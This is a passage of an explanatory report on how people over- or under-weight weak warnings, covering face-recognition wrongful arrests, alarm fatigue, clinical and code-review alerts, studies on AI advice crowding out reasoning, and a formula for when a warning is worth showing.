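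These cases suggest that some officers gave a match far too much weight. A Washington Post investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found a police report that described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In another, police wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. Biometric Update reports that a "93 percent match" preceded an arrest in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Prosecutors later filed no charges. A similarity score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance that the software has found the culprit, especially when the culprit may not be in the database.

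The Post found that most of the arrests it examined went against the departments' own policies, which told officers to corroborate face recognition matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a similar allegation in Florence, Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. His lawsuit alleges that the department allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided the case.

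The judge also saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the arrest warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A magistrate who doesn't know that an identification rests on a flag cannot give that flag the right weight.

The same kind of information can get lost between police departments. In Yu and Wessler's account of the Kimberlee Williams case, a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face-recognition software had identified her. The investigator told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. To detectives in those two counties, a weak lead looked like an ordinary identification, apparently backed by another police investigation. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

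Witness line-ups can make a false match look even more certain. The software selects someone who resembles the culprit, and police then show a witness that person's photo alongside photos of people who look less like the culprit. When the witness picks the lookalike, police may count this as independent confirmation, although the resemblance explains both results. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up.

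### What the arrest cases cannot show

Individual cases can show that a false match led to an arrest. Kimberlee Williams lived halfway across the country from the crimes, and the police had no other lead to her, so without the match they would almost certainly not have arrested her. The match's role is less clear when a witness or other evidence also pointed to the suspect. Some accounts also come from unresolved lawsuits. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports Angela Lipps's allegation that police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a match as grounds for arrest without corroborating it.

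We can't tell from these cases how often police overreact to a false match, because wrongful arrests are reported in the news, while false matches that detectives correctly reject leave little record. Fourteen arrests from 100 false matches would indicate a severe problem, but fourteen from 100,000 would indicate a much rarer one. The number of arrests is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026, fewer than Yu and Wessler, and some people may never learn that face recognition played a part in their arrest.

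The London trials show how much the missing cases can matter. Someone who saw only the 22 completed stops would know that 14 were mistakes, but not that officers had dismissed another 16 alerts without stopping anyone. Even the full count doesn't show how good the officers' judgment was, because nobody checked the identities of the people in those 16 alerts, and some of the dismissals may also have been mistakes.

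## When do people stop responding to warnings?

Police who arrested someone on a false match took a weak lead too seriously. People who receive warnings all day often have the opposite problem and stop responding, even to true ones. This decline in response after many false or useless warnings is called *alarm fatigue*. When false alarms cause it, psychologists call it the *cry-wolf effect*.

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm system. *Compliance* means acting on an alarm as if the problem were real, and *reliance* means carrying on as normal while the system is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance. An editor who has learned that most flags on references are wrong may ignore them but still assume that unflagged references are fine.

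Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, gave people flying simulated drones a fault monitor that was either always right or right 60% of the time. The unreliable monitor was prone to false alarms for one group and to misses for another. The results fitted the distinction between compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). In some other experiments, false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance.

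### Answering one alarm in ten

People often respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit known as *probability matching*. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest used an all-or-nothing strategy.

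Matching wastes the information in an alarm. Suppose a person receives 100 alerts, 10 of them true, and cannot tell which:

| Response | True cases caught | False alerts answered | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Answer a random 10 | 1 on average | 9 | 82 |

Answering a random 10 of the 100 alerts misses nine of the ten true cases on average, and produces fewer right decisions than ignoring every alert. It is never the best policy. If catching a true case gains *m* and answering an alert loses *c*, answering everything gains 10*m* − 100*c*, and answering a random tenth gains a tenth of that. The person should therefore answer every alert if *m* is more than ten times *c*, and none if it is less.

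Someone who can pick out the more suspicious alerts might catch most of the true cases by answering only 10 alerts in 100, so a low response rate doesn't prove that they are matching.

The first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) made this kind of selection impossible. In it, 56 students played operators at a chemical plant. When a red light marked a container as faulty, they had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones, so every alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers varied only how common faults were, which set the precision at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had 100 practice trials with feedback and then saw the true figures.

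In the second half of the experiment, participants answered about 16% of the alarms when the precision was 10%, and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. At the lower levels, participants used different strategies, although their average response rates resembled matching, which means answering alarms as often as they are right. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all. Those who answered some did so more often than matching predicts, responding to 20% of the alarms at 10% precision, 47% at 30% and 66% at 50%.

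Participants earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when precision was below 50%. The cry-wolf effect was a sensible response for participants whose alarms fell below that level. The results also show that people can take base rates into account, since only the base rate differed between the groups. Knowing the precision, rather than having to work it out, probably helped them.

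### When people can check an alarm

Most people who receive a warning can check it before deciding. In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open a display that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision, but on only 82% at 70% precision, where they more often complied without checking. But participants worked more slowly in the three groups with the lowest precision, completing about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

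Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only a little, and adding a third task reduced it more. At 10% precision, participants with the third task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50% precision, they still checked more often than they did anything else.

Participants were also more willing to risk a needless repair than a missed fault, although both errors lost them the same number of points. At 90% precision, many complied without checking and accepted a 10% chance of being wrong. At 10% precision, ignoring the alarm carried the same risk, but few took it unless they were very busy. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may see a miss as more serious, or may find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

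When checking was easy, participants relied less on the green lights if the lights were even slightly less accurate. In the second experiment, they left the green lights unchecked when 98% of them were right, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were right.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors who prescribe electronically dismiss a large share of the alerts they see about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

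Doctors who override an alert and prescribe the drug may still take the precaution it recommends. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have chosen whichever reason closed the alert window fastest.

Overriding can also be the right decision. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often, and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. A high override rate can therefore result from both good judgment and dangerous neglect.

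Doctors accept most medical alerts in some systems. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors accepted between 71% and 78%, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a much rarer alert, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these 2,361 alerts overall, and between 60% and 66% each year from 2020 to 2024.

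The doctors also responded to painkiller alerts differently depending on the patient's history, accepting 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk. Doctors who were matching, or tired of alerts in general, would have no reason to make this distinction.

Some alert fatigue is real. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss the true ones among the false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and sometimes deliberately switched them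 off.

### AI code review and security reports

Software developers had trouble with false warnings long before generative AI. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study of 30 open-source projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the warnings from automated security scanners. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found that more than two-thirds of the papers it reviewed named false positives as a problem. A developer can spend hours on a report before finding that nothing is wrong.

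Studies disagree about how often developers act on comments from AI code reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined over 22,000 comments from 16 tools, mostly built on older models. Developers changed the code after 60% of valid comments by people, but only 1% to 19% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. They were more likely to act when someone had deliberately started the AI review, much as people who asked for a lie detector's verdict followed it more often.

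Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found much higher figures for newer tools. Among 54,713 comments, developers marked 73% of those by Copilot as resolved, 67% of those by Cursor and 55% of those by Codex. Marking a comment as resolved doesn't require changing any code, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Developers replied to only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions. In about a quarter, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved, and in another quarter, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose. Developers dismissed the comment as incorrect in only one in seven. But developers who reply may differ from those who don't, so these shares are weak evidence about the comments that nobody answered.

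The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have to assess every security report they receive. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the genuine share had recovered to 15% or 16%, but the number of reports had doubled.

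Better reports did not reduce the team's work. If the genuine share rises from 5% to 15% while the volume doubles, the number of reports that are not vulnerabilities still rises by about 80%. Genuine reports also take time because someone has to fix the problem. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said the team was receiving more than one report a day and described unprecedented pressure, even though the reports were better than ever.

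In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 vulnerability reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the team found that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The reports had a precision of 11% as warnings of vulnerabilities and 91% as warnings that something was wrong with the code.

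The maintainers still can't safely ignore such reports, because the same scanner had found a flaw that Stenberg ranks among curl's worst in a long time. Some maintainers also sell support to customers who expect secure software. In October the project began handling less serious reports in public, partly so that more people could help check them.

### From the first warning to the hundredth

Too many warnings can overwhelm people even before they learn to distrust them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this overload from desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert because they have seen it repeatedly. The 2025 review of hospital systems reports that the study found clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them. Removing false alarms reduces overload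 only if it also reduces the total work, as the curl maintainers discovered.

Feedback determines whether people learn how good a warning system is. If 10% of a tool's flags are right and its errors are unrelated, the first ten flags will all be false for about 35% of new users. These users may decide that the tool is worthless and stop checking its flags, so they will not notice if it improves. People who never learn whether the flags were right could also keep trusting a poor tool. Impressions can persist even after the facts change. Stenberg says that many people still believe curl receives mostly invented reports, although these had practically stopped by spring 2026.

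A nurse who gets the hundredth alert of a shift is less likely to respond than someone who gets one rare warning from a chat assistant about a doubtful reference in a letter, even if both warnings are equally good evidence. The nurse may remember dozens of false alarms and have other patients waiting, but could face serious blame for missing a true one. The letter writer is more likely to overreact, having probably never seen the assistant give a false warning, but may have time to look up the reference.

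People may give too much weight to the first few weak warnings but not to later ones. Suppose a user starts by believing that 70% of a tool's flags are right, as firmly as if they had seen seven correct flags out of ten. In fact only 10% are right. If the user learns whether each flag was right and updates correctly, their estimate will fall to about 30% after 20 flags and 15% after 100.

This user's behaviour could change much more abruptly than their beliefs. If checking a flag is worthwhile only when it has at least a 20% chance of being right, they will check every flag at first and stop after about 50. At that point they still think the flags are twice as reliable as they really are. Someone who ignores warnings may therefore still be overestimating them, and we can't tell this from the override rate alone.

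None of the experiments described so far followed the same people from overweighting their first warnings to neglecting later ones. Manzey and colleagues came closest, since their first two experiments each had two blocks of 100 trials. When participants could not check alarms, their responses to high and low precision differed more in the second block. When they could check, they ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so exposure does not always lead to neglect. But participants had already practised and seen the true error rates, which would probably have corrected any initial overreaction. Ancker and colleagues studied repeated exposure using health records, which contain clinicians' responses to alerts but not how likely they thought each alert was to be right.

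## How can a warning displace a person's own reasoning?

A warning can change how people think about a case, as well as how likely they believe a problem is. A reader who sees one may skip a search they would otherwise have made, interpret ambiguous details differently, or commit to an answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". *Crowding out* occurs when a machine's output makes a person search less, reason less or become less ready to suspend judgment. It isn't always harmful, since nobody needs to re-add figures that a calculator has already added. But someone who stops reasoning is less likely to notice when a weak warning is wrong.

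Psychologists have identified several ways this could happen, mostly in experiments that did not involve AI.

### Naming a possibility

Simply naming a possibility can make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In the theory, each description has a level of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems:

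judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

A description that lists specific possibilities usually gets more support than a general one. The list may remind people of something they had overlooked, or draw their attention to something they already knew.

Doctors show this effect too. For *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69% on average, although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both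 lists, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

In a second experiment, 52 physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' average estimates added up to 99%. People therefore overestimate a specific possibility when its alternatives stay vague, rather than overestimating whatever they are asked about.

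This suggests that asking "Is this reference faulty?" should not raise anyone's estimate, but that a warning naming a particular fault might. The effect could still be small for rare problems. Going from 50% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and the same increase in odds would raise a 2% estimate to only about 4%. The reference checker's flag in the earlier example justifies an estimate of 7.5%.

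Naming a possibility can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although it gave no new evidence for any of them.

A poorly chosen example can instead make a problem seem less likely. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes earlier research in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The named diseases may have replaced more common ones that people would have thought of themselves. An assistant that warns of "a wrong page range or some other error" could make a reader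 think of page ranges and forget that the whole reference might be invented.

### Numbers as anchors

*Anchoring* is the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number that people have just considered. In a 1974 demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

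Unlike the wheel's number, an AI's probability usually contains some information, so moving towards it is not a mistake in itself. Anchoring would be a problem if people stayed too close to the number when they had reason to discount it. For example, a reader who knows that a displayed "30%" comes from a collection with far more faulty references than usual might still not lower their estimate far enough below 30%.

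Anchoring is hard to separate from other effects of a warning. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that a patient's suggestion of a serious disease is more than a neutral reference point because it brings a specific hypothesis to mind. A doctor who holds on to that hypothesis may be favouring evidence that confirms it. The random face-match scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment are similarly ambiguous because participants had reason to think the scores were real evidence. A bare flag contains no number, so it cannot anchor anyone in the strict sense.

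### Seeing what the warning named

A suggested diagnosis can change what people see as well as what they conclude. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught students ten diagnoses that can be made from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The students then listed the features of new tracings, each shown with a tentative diagnosis that was either correct or a plausible alternative. The suggestion strongly influenced which features they reported. Telling them the only three possible diagnoses did not reduce its influence.

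Suggestions can affect experienced specialists too. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) gave expert and novice radiologists difficult X-rays with invented patient histories. The same X-ray could come with a history that suggested bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, or one that suggested a healthy patient. The histories affected both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported.

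This can lead people to count a warning twice. Suppose an editor sees a flag on a reference and then decides that a slightly unusual journal abbreviation looks wrong. If it looks wrong only because of the flag, it is not new evidence. An editor who treats it as independent confirmation makes the same error as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice, but is less likely to notice the error because the abbreviation seems like their own discovery.

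According to *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, a thesis on how clinicians read patients' appearance, changing the credibility of a suggested diagnosis strongly affected their conclusions but only slightly affected the features they reported. Suggesting a competing diagnosis afterwards did not make them reinterpret what they had seen. A reader who knows that a warning is doubtful might therefore reject its conclusion but still interpret the evidence partly as the warning suggested.

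People may also stop looking for other explanations too soon. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) timed 58 medical students on cases with and without a distracting symptom. Students should have taken longer if the distraction made them weigh more hypotheses, and less time if it made them settle on one early. As their title indicates, the researchers favour the second explanation, which doctors call *premature closure*.

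Suggestions don't always narrow people's thinking. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) cite three studies in which early lists of possible diagnoses made family doctors more accurate. They looked for the reason in three experiments of their own and found no clear and consistent effect on the doctors' reasoning. In the first, 194 doctors named a likely diagnosis, saw or did not see a list of about 20 suggestions, and then read further test results. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, a difference that was not significant.

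The doctors' confidence in their own first diagnosis mattered much more. When it was high, they searched less, evaluated evidence with more bias and changed their minds less often. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that a list could make this worse if doctors find their own diagnosis on it. These results don't contradict the experiments with heart tracings, because an alphabetical list of 20 diseases is very different from a single named suspicion.

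### Assuming that a mention matters

In conversation, people assume that what someone chooses to say is relevant, a principle associated with the philosopher Paul Grice. If a colleague says "You might want to check that reference", the listener assumes that the colleague has a decent reason. This assumption is usually right about colleagues, but it is less reliable for software that flags everything above a low cut-off. Most of the reference checker's flags are wrong, so a reader who trusts them in the same way will believe them too readily.

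An extreme example comes from *Misleading one detail: a preventable mode of diagnostic error*, in which 51 hospital doctors diagnosed ten written cases, each containing one misleading detail. They misdiagnosed 90% of cases, compared with 30% without the detail. Warning them about potentially misleading information did not improve their accuracy. The doctors had some reason to think the detail mattered, because whoever writes a short case description chooses what to include. They may also have fixed on it for other reasons, such as how well it matched a familiar disease.

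Relevance could also explain some of the results on naming possibilities, since a question about appendicitis may imply that appendicitis is plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, people would overestimate either outcome when there are only two, and the students did not. The physicians who judged the heart attack case knew that other physicians were judging different outcomes. In other experiments, the effect appeared even though people knew the researchers had picked the possibility at random.

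### Blame for ignoring a warning

A person can think that a warning is probably false and follow it anyway, because ignoring it would look bad if it turned out to be true. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on this in which members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One of the five versions of the case did not mention AI. The other four differed in whether an AI had detected the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rates.

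*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by the radiology software company AZmed, describes a study in which 1,334 participants acted as jurors and judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 72.9% held the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for ignoring a correct flag on the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

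Extra blame of this size could lead a careful radiologist to follow up more cases after a flag, even if the flag did not change their estimate of the chance of a bleed. Suppose a radiologist cares only about blame, and a missed bleed brings 20 times as much blame as a needless follow-up when the AI raises no flag. Following up is then worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above 4.8%. If the blame for a miss rises in proportion to the share of jurors who would find the radiologist liable, a flag raises it to about 29 times the blame for a needless follow-up, and the threshold falls to 3.3%.

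The experiment did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who ordered needless tests after a false flag. Manzey and colleagues suggested that people find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a system, which fits the jurors' verdicts but remains a conjecture. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors in a follow-up reacted differently to a radiologist who had overridden a correct AI flag, depending on how the radiologist had used the AI.

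### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) offers more direct evidence of crowding out. It reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that gave people AI answers and recorded whether they still admitted they didn't know. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer.

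The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. For example, when asked what car a character drives in an Italian comedy, it described a Fiat 500, but the car is a blue Toyota Aygo. Participants did not know how unreliable the model was.

In the first experiment, participants with no AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so a second experiment used recordings of its wrong answers. In that experiment, the rate of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%.

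The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Participants chose whether to see the AI's answer in experiments 2 and 3, but it appeared automatically in experiment 4.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
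|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unrequested advice reduced "I don't know" answers about as much as advice that people could ask for, so asking for advice cannot explain the effect.

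Payment helped a little. It made participants ask for the AI's answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and give more correct answers when they had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, payment raised the rate of declining by similar amounts with and without AI.

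Paid participants still lost more money with the AI. Based on the figures for experiment 3, participants without AI would have lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and those with AI about 36 cents. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. AI raised average confidence on a 100-point scale from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why participants without AI declined to answer less often in that experiment than in the others.

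### Did these people stop thinking?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the AI was usually wrong. Relying on it did turn out badly, but participants may still have had sensible reasons for doing so. Under the payment rule, anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time should have answered. An average confidence of about 75 suggests that many participants did think so. This belief was false for these six questions but might be reasonable for film trivia in general. Newer models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the questions correctly.

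The experiments show that people gave up answers they could have reached alone. Without payment, participants who had no AI were right 27.5% of the time, while those who had it were right 9.2% of the time. If participants had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have been right at least as often as those without it. They may have given up their own answers because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made guessing feel less risky, or because a fluent answer stopped them noticing their own uncertainty. The researchers list these three explanations but did not test them against each other. They also tested only one type of question and did not test an AI that was usually right.

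The participants moved much further toward the advice than people usually do in experiments on advice, where the average shift is about a third of the way, possibly because they had not committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Many of the earlier experiments asked for a first estimate, which gave people a position to defend.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

A person can check the answer to a logic puzzle much more easily than the color of a half-remembered turtle. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

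Participants could consult a chatbot that gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with equal confidence. The researchers use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In the first of three experiments, 359 people took part in a laboratory:

| Situation | Puzzles solved | Followed the chatbot, if consulted |
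|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | |
| Chatbot available, right answer | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot available, wrong answer | 31.5% | 79.8% |

The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is good evidence that wrong answers displaced correct reasoning. The 79.8% figure is weaker evidence, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway, so some of those who "followed" it may have made the same mistake independently.

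When the chatbot was right half the time, participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77% compared with 65% without the chatbot. Participants who got more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

People reasoned more for themselves when they received a bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback. In the third experiment, this combination raised the rate at which they rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Even then, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when a wrong chatbot answer was available, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. The bonus and feedback weren't tested separately, so it's unclear which of them helped. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered overall accuracy, but there was no clear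 evidence that it made people less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence before and after AI advice

AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan.

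In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from a version of GPT-4. Those who asked for it started with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Afterwards, those who took advice were more confident in the AI, and those who declined it were more confident in themselves. These differences could come from who asks for advice, so in the second experiment the researchers chose at random which of 300 people received it. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

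The researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan. Participants who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice that the step was missing. In at least the first experiment, this happened even though they saw an on-screen notice that AI systems can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information. Everyone who saw the advice also saw the notice, so its effect can't be measured. It may have helped somewhat, but it did not make people check thoroughly.

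### From confident answers to doubtful warnings

An answer and a warning can affect a person's reasoning in opposite ways. The chatbots in these experiments gave people answers they didn't have or might have worked out themselves. A flag on a reference gives a reader who was about to accept it a reason to hesitate, so it could lead to more checking and more "I don't know" answers. The flag is more likely to displace reasoning if the reader deletes the reference without looking it up, or checks only the flagged references.

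The answers were also fluent and confident. Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender most readily to such answers, and to think harder when an answer is hard to process or contradicts their expectations. They did not vary either feature, however. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people made the most effort when the AI was uncertain. An explicit statement of doubt may therefore displace less reasoning than a bare flag, which leaves people to guess how certain the system is.

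Telling people that a warning is probably wrong would likely weaken some mechanisms more than others. It corrects the assumption that nobody would mention an unlikely problem, and the mock jurors were more forgiving once they knew that half of the AI's flags were false. But the warning still raises the possibility of a problem, and in the thesis on suggested diagnoses, lower credibility did little to change which features clinicians reported. A radiologist given a doubtful warning about a shadow on a scan could be free to disagree and still be more inclined to see the shadow.

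## When should an unsure assistant stay silent?

An assistant that checks references could report everything from a near-certain error to a faint suspicion. Each warning takes some of the reader's time, and a false one may lead the reader to delete a sound reference. But each suspicion the assistant withholds might be a real error. The right confidence cut-off for issuing a warning depends on how much each of these outcomes matters.

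### The chance at which a warning is worth showing

Let B be the benefit of a true warning, C the harm of a false one, and A the attention that every warning costs. If the chance of a problem is p, the expected gain from showing the warning is:

pB − (1 − p)C − A

This is above zero, so the warning is worth showing, when:

p > (C + A) / (B + C)

Suppose that catching a faulty reference is worth 100 points, a false warning does 5 points of harm, and reading any warning takes away 2 points. A warning is then worth showing if its chance of being right is above 7/105, or about 7%. It can be worth showing even if it is more than 90% likely to be wrong, because at these values one true warning makes up for 14 false ones.

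Overweighting raises the threshold because it makes false warnings more harmful. A reader who treats a weak flag as near-proof will delete more sound references. If this doubles C to 10, the threshold rises to about 11%, and one true warning makes up for only about eight false ones. The reference checker in the earlier example, whose flags are right 7.5% of the time, would no longer meet the threshold.

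The benefit of a warning also depends on what the reader would have done without it. If readers would have caught half of the errors anyway, B falls to 50 and the original threshold rises to about 13%. Alarm fatigue also raises the threshold, because readers who ignore most warnings still spend time glancing at them. If they act on only one in five warnings, right or wrong, the threshold is about 14%.

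Developers have to apply the threshold to each case, because a tool's average precision can hide flags that are not worth showing. Suppose they can make the reference checker stricter, so that it catches 40% of the faulty references instead of 80% but flags only 5% of the sound ones instead of 20%. These are the results for 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty:

| Setting | True flags | False flags | Precision | Total value in points |
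|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 196 |
| Stricter | 8 | 49 | 14% | 441 |

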